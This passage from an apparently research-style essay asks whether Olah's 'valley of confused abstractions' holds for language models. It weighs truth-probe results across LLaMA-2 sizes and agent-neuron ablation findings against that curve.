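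*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), Evan Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's thinking, predicts a more complicated relationship between capability and interpretability. On this view, very simple models are fairly easy to understand, while models of middling ability use confused abstractions that match no human concept well. Stronger models learn clearer concepts and become easier to understand again, until their concepts eventually become alien to people. A later post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, calls this pattern a vague intuition, notes that it seemed to be about image-recognition networks, and asks whether it applies to language models.

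Some truth-probe results fit the climb out of this valley. LLaMA-2-13B had opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, which is a reasonable example of a confused abstraction, while the 70-billion-parameter model had a common direction. But the 7-billion-parameter model was no clearer than the 13-billion-parameter one, so these three models show no descent into the valley. Wu and Wei's probes don't show one either, because their error fell fairly steadily between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

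The descent in Olah's curve could lie among smaller models, and Griffiths and Musolesi's neuron results are slight evidence of it. In their own four models, switching off the agent neurons hurt performance on agent questions in the two smallest and improved it in the two largest, though each result comes from a single run. Yet linear probes on individual layers became more accurate as the models got larger. A larger network can therefore be harder to understand neuron by neuron even when probes on it are more accurate. Probe accuracy alone can't confirm or refute Olah's curve, because a simple model may be easy to understand even if it represents nothing that matches the experimenter's labels.
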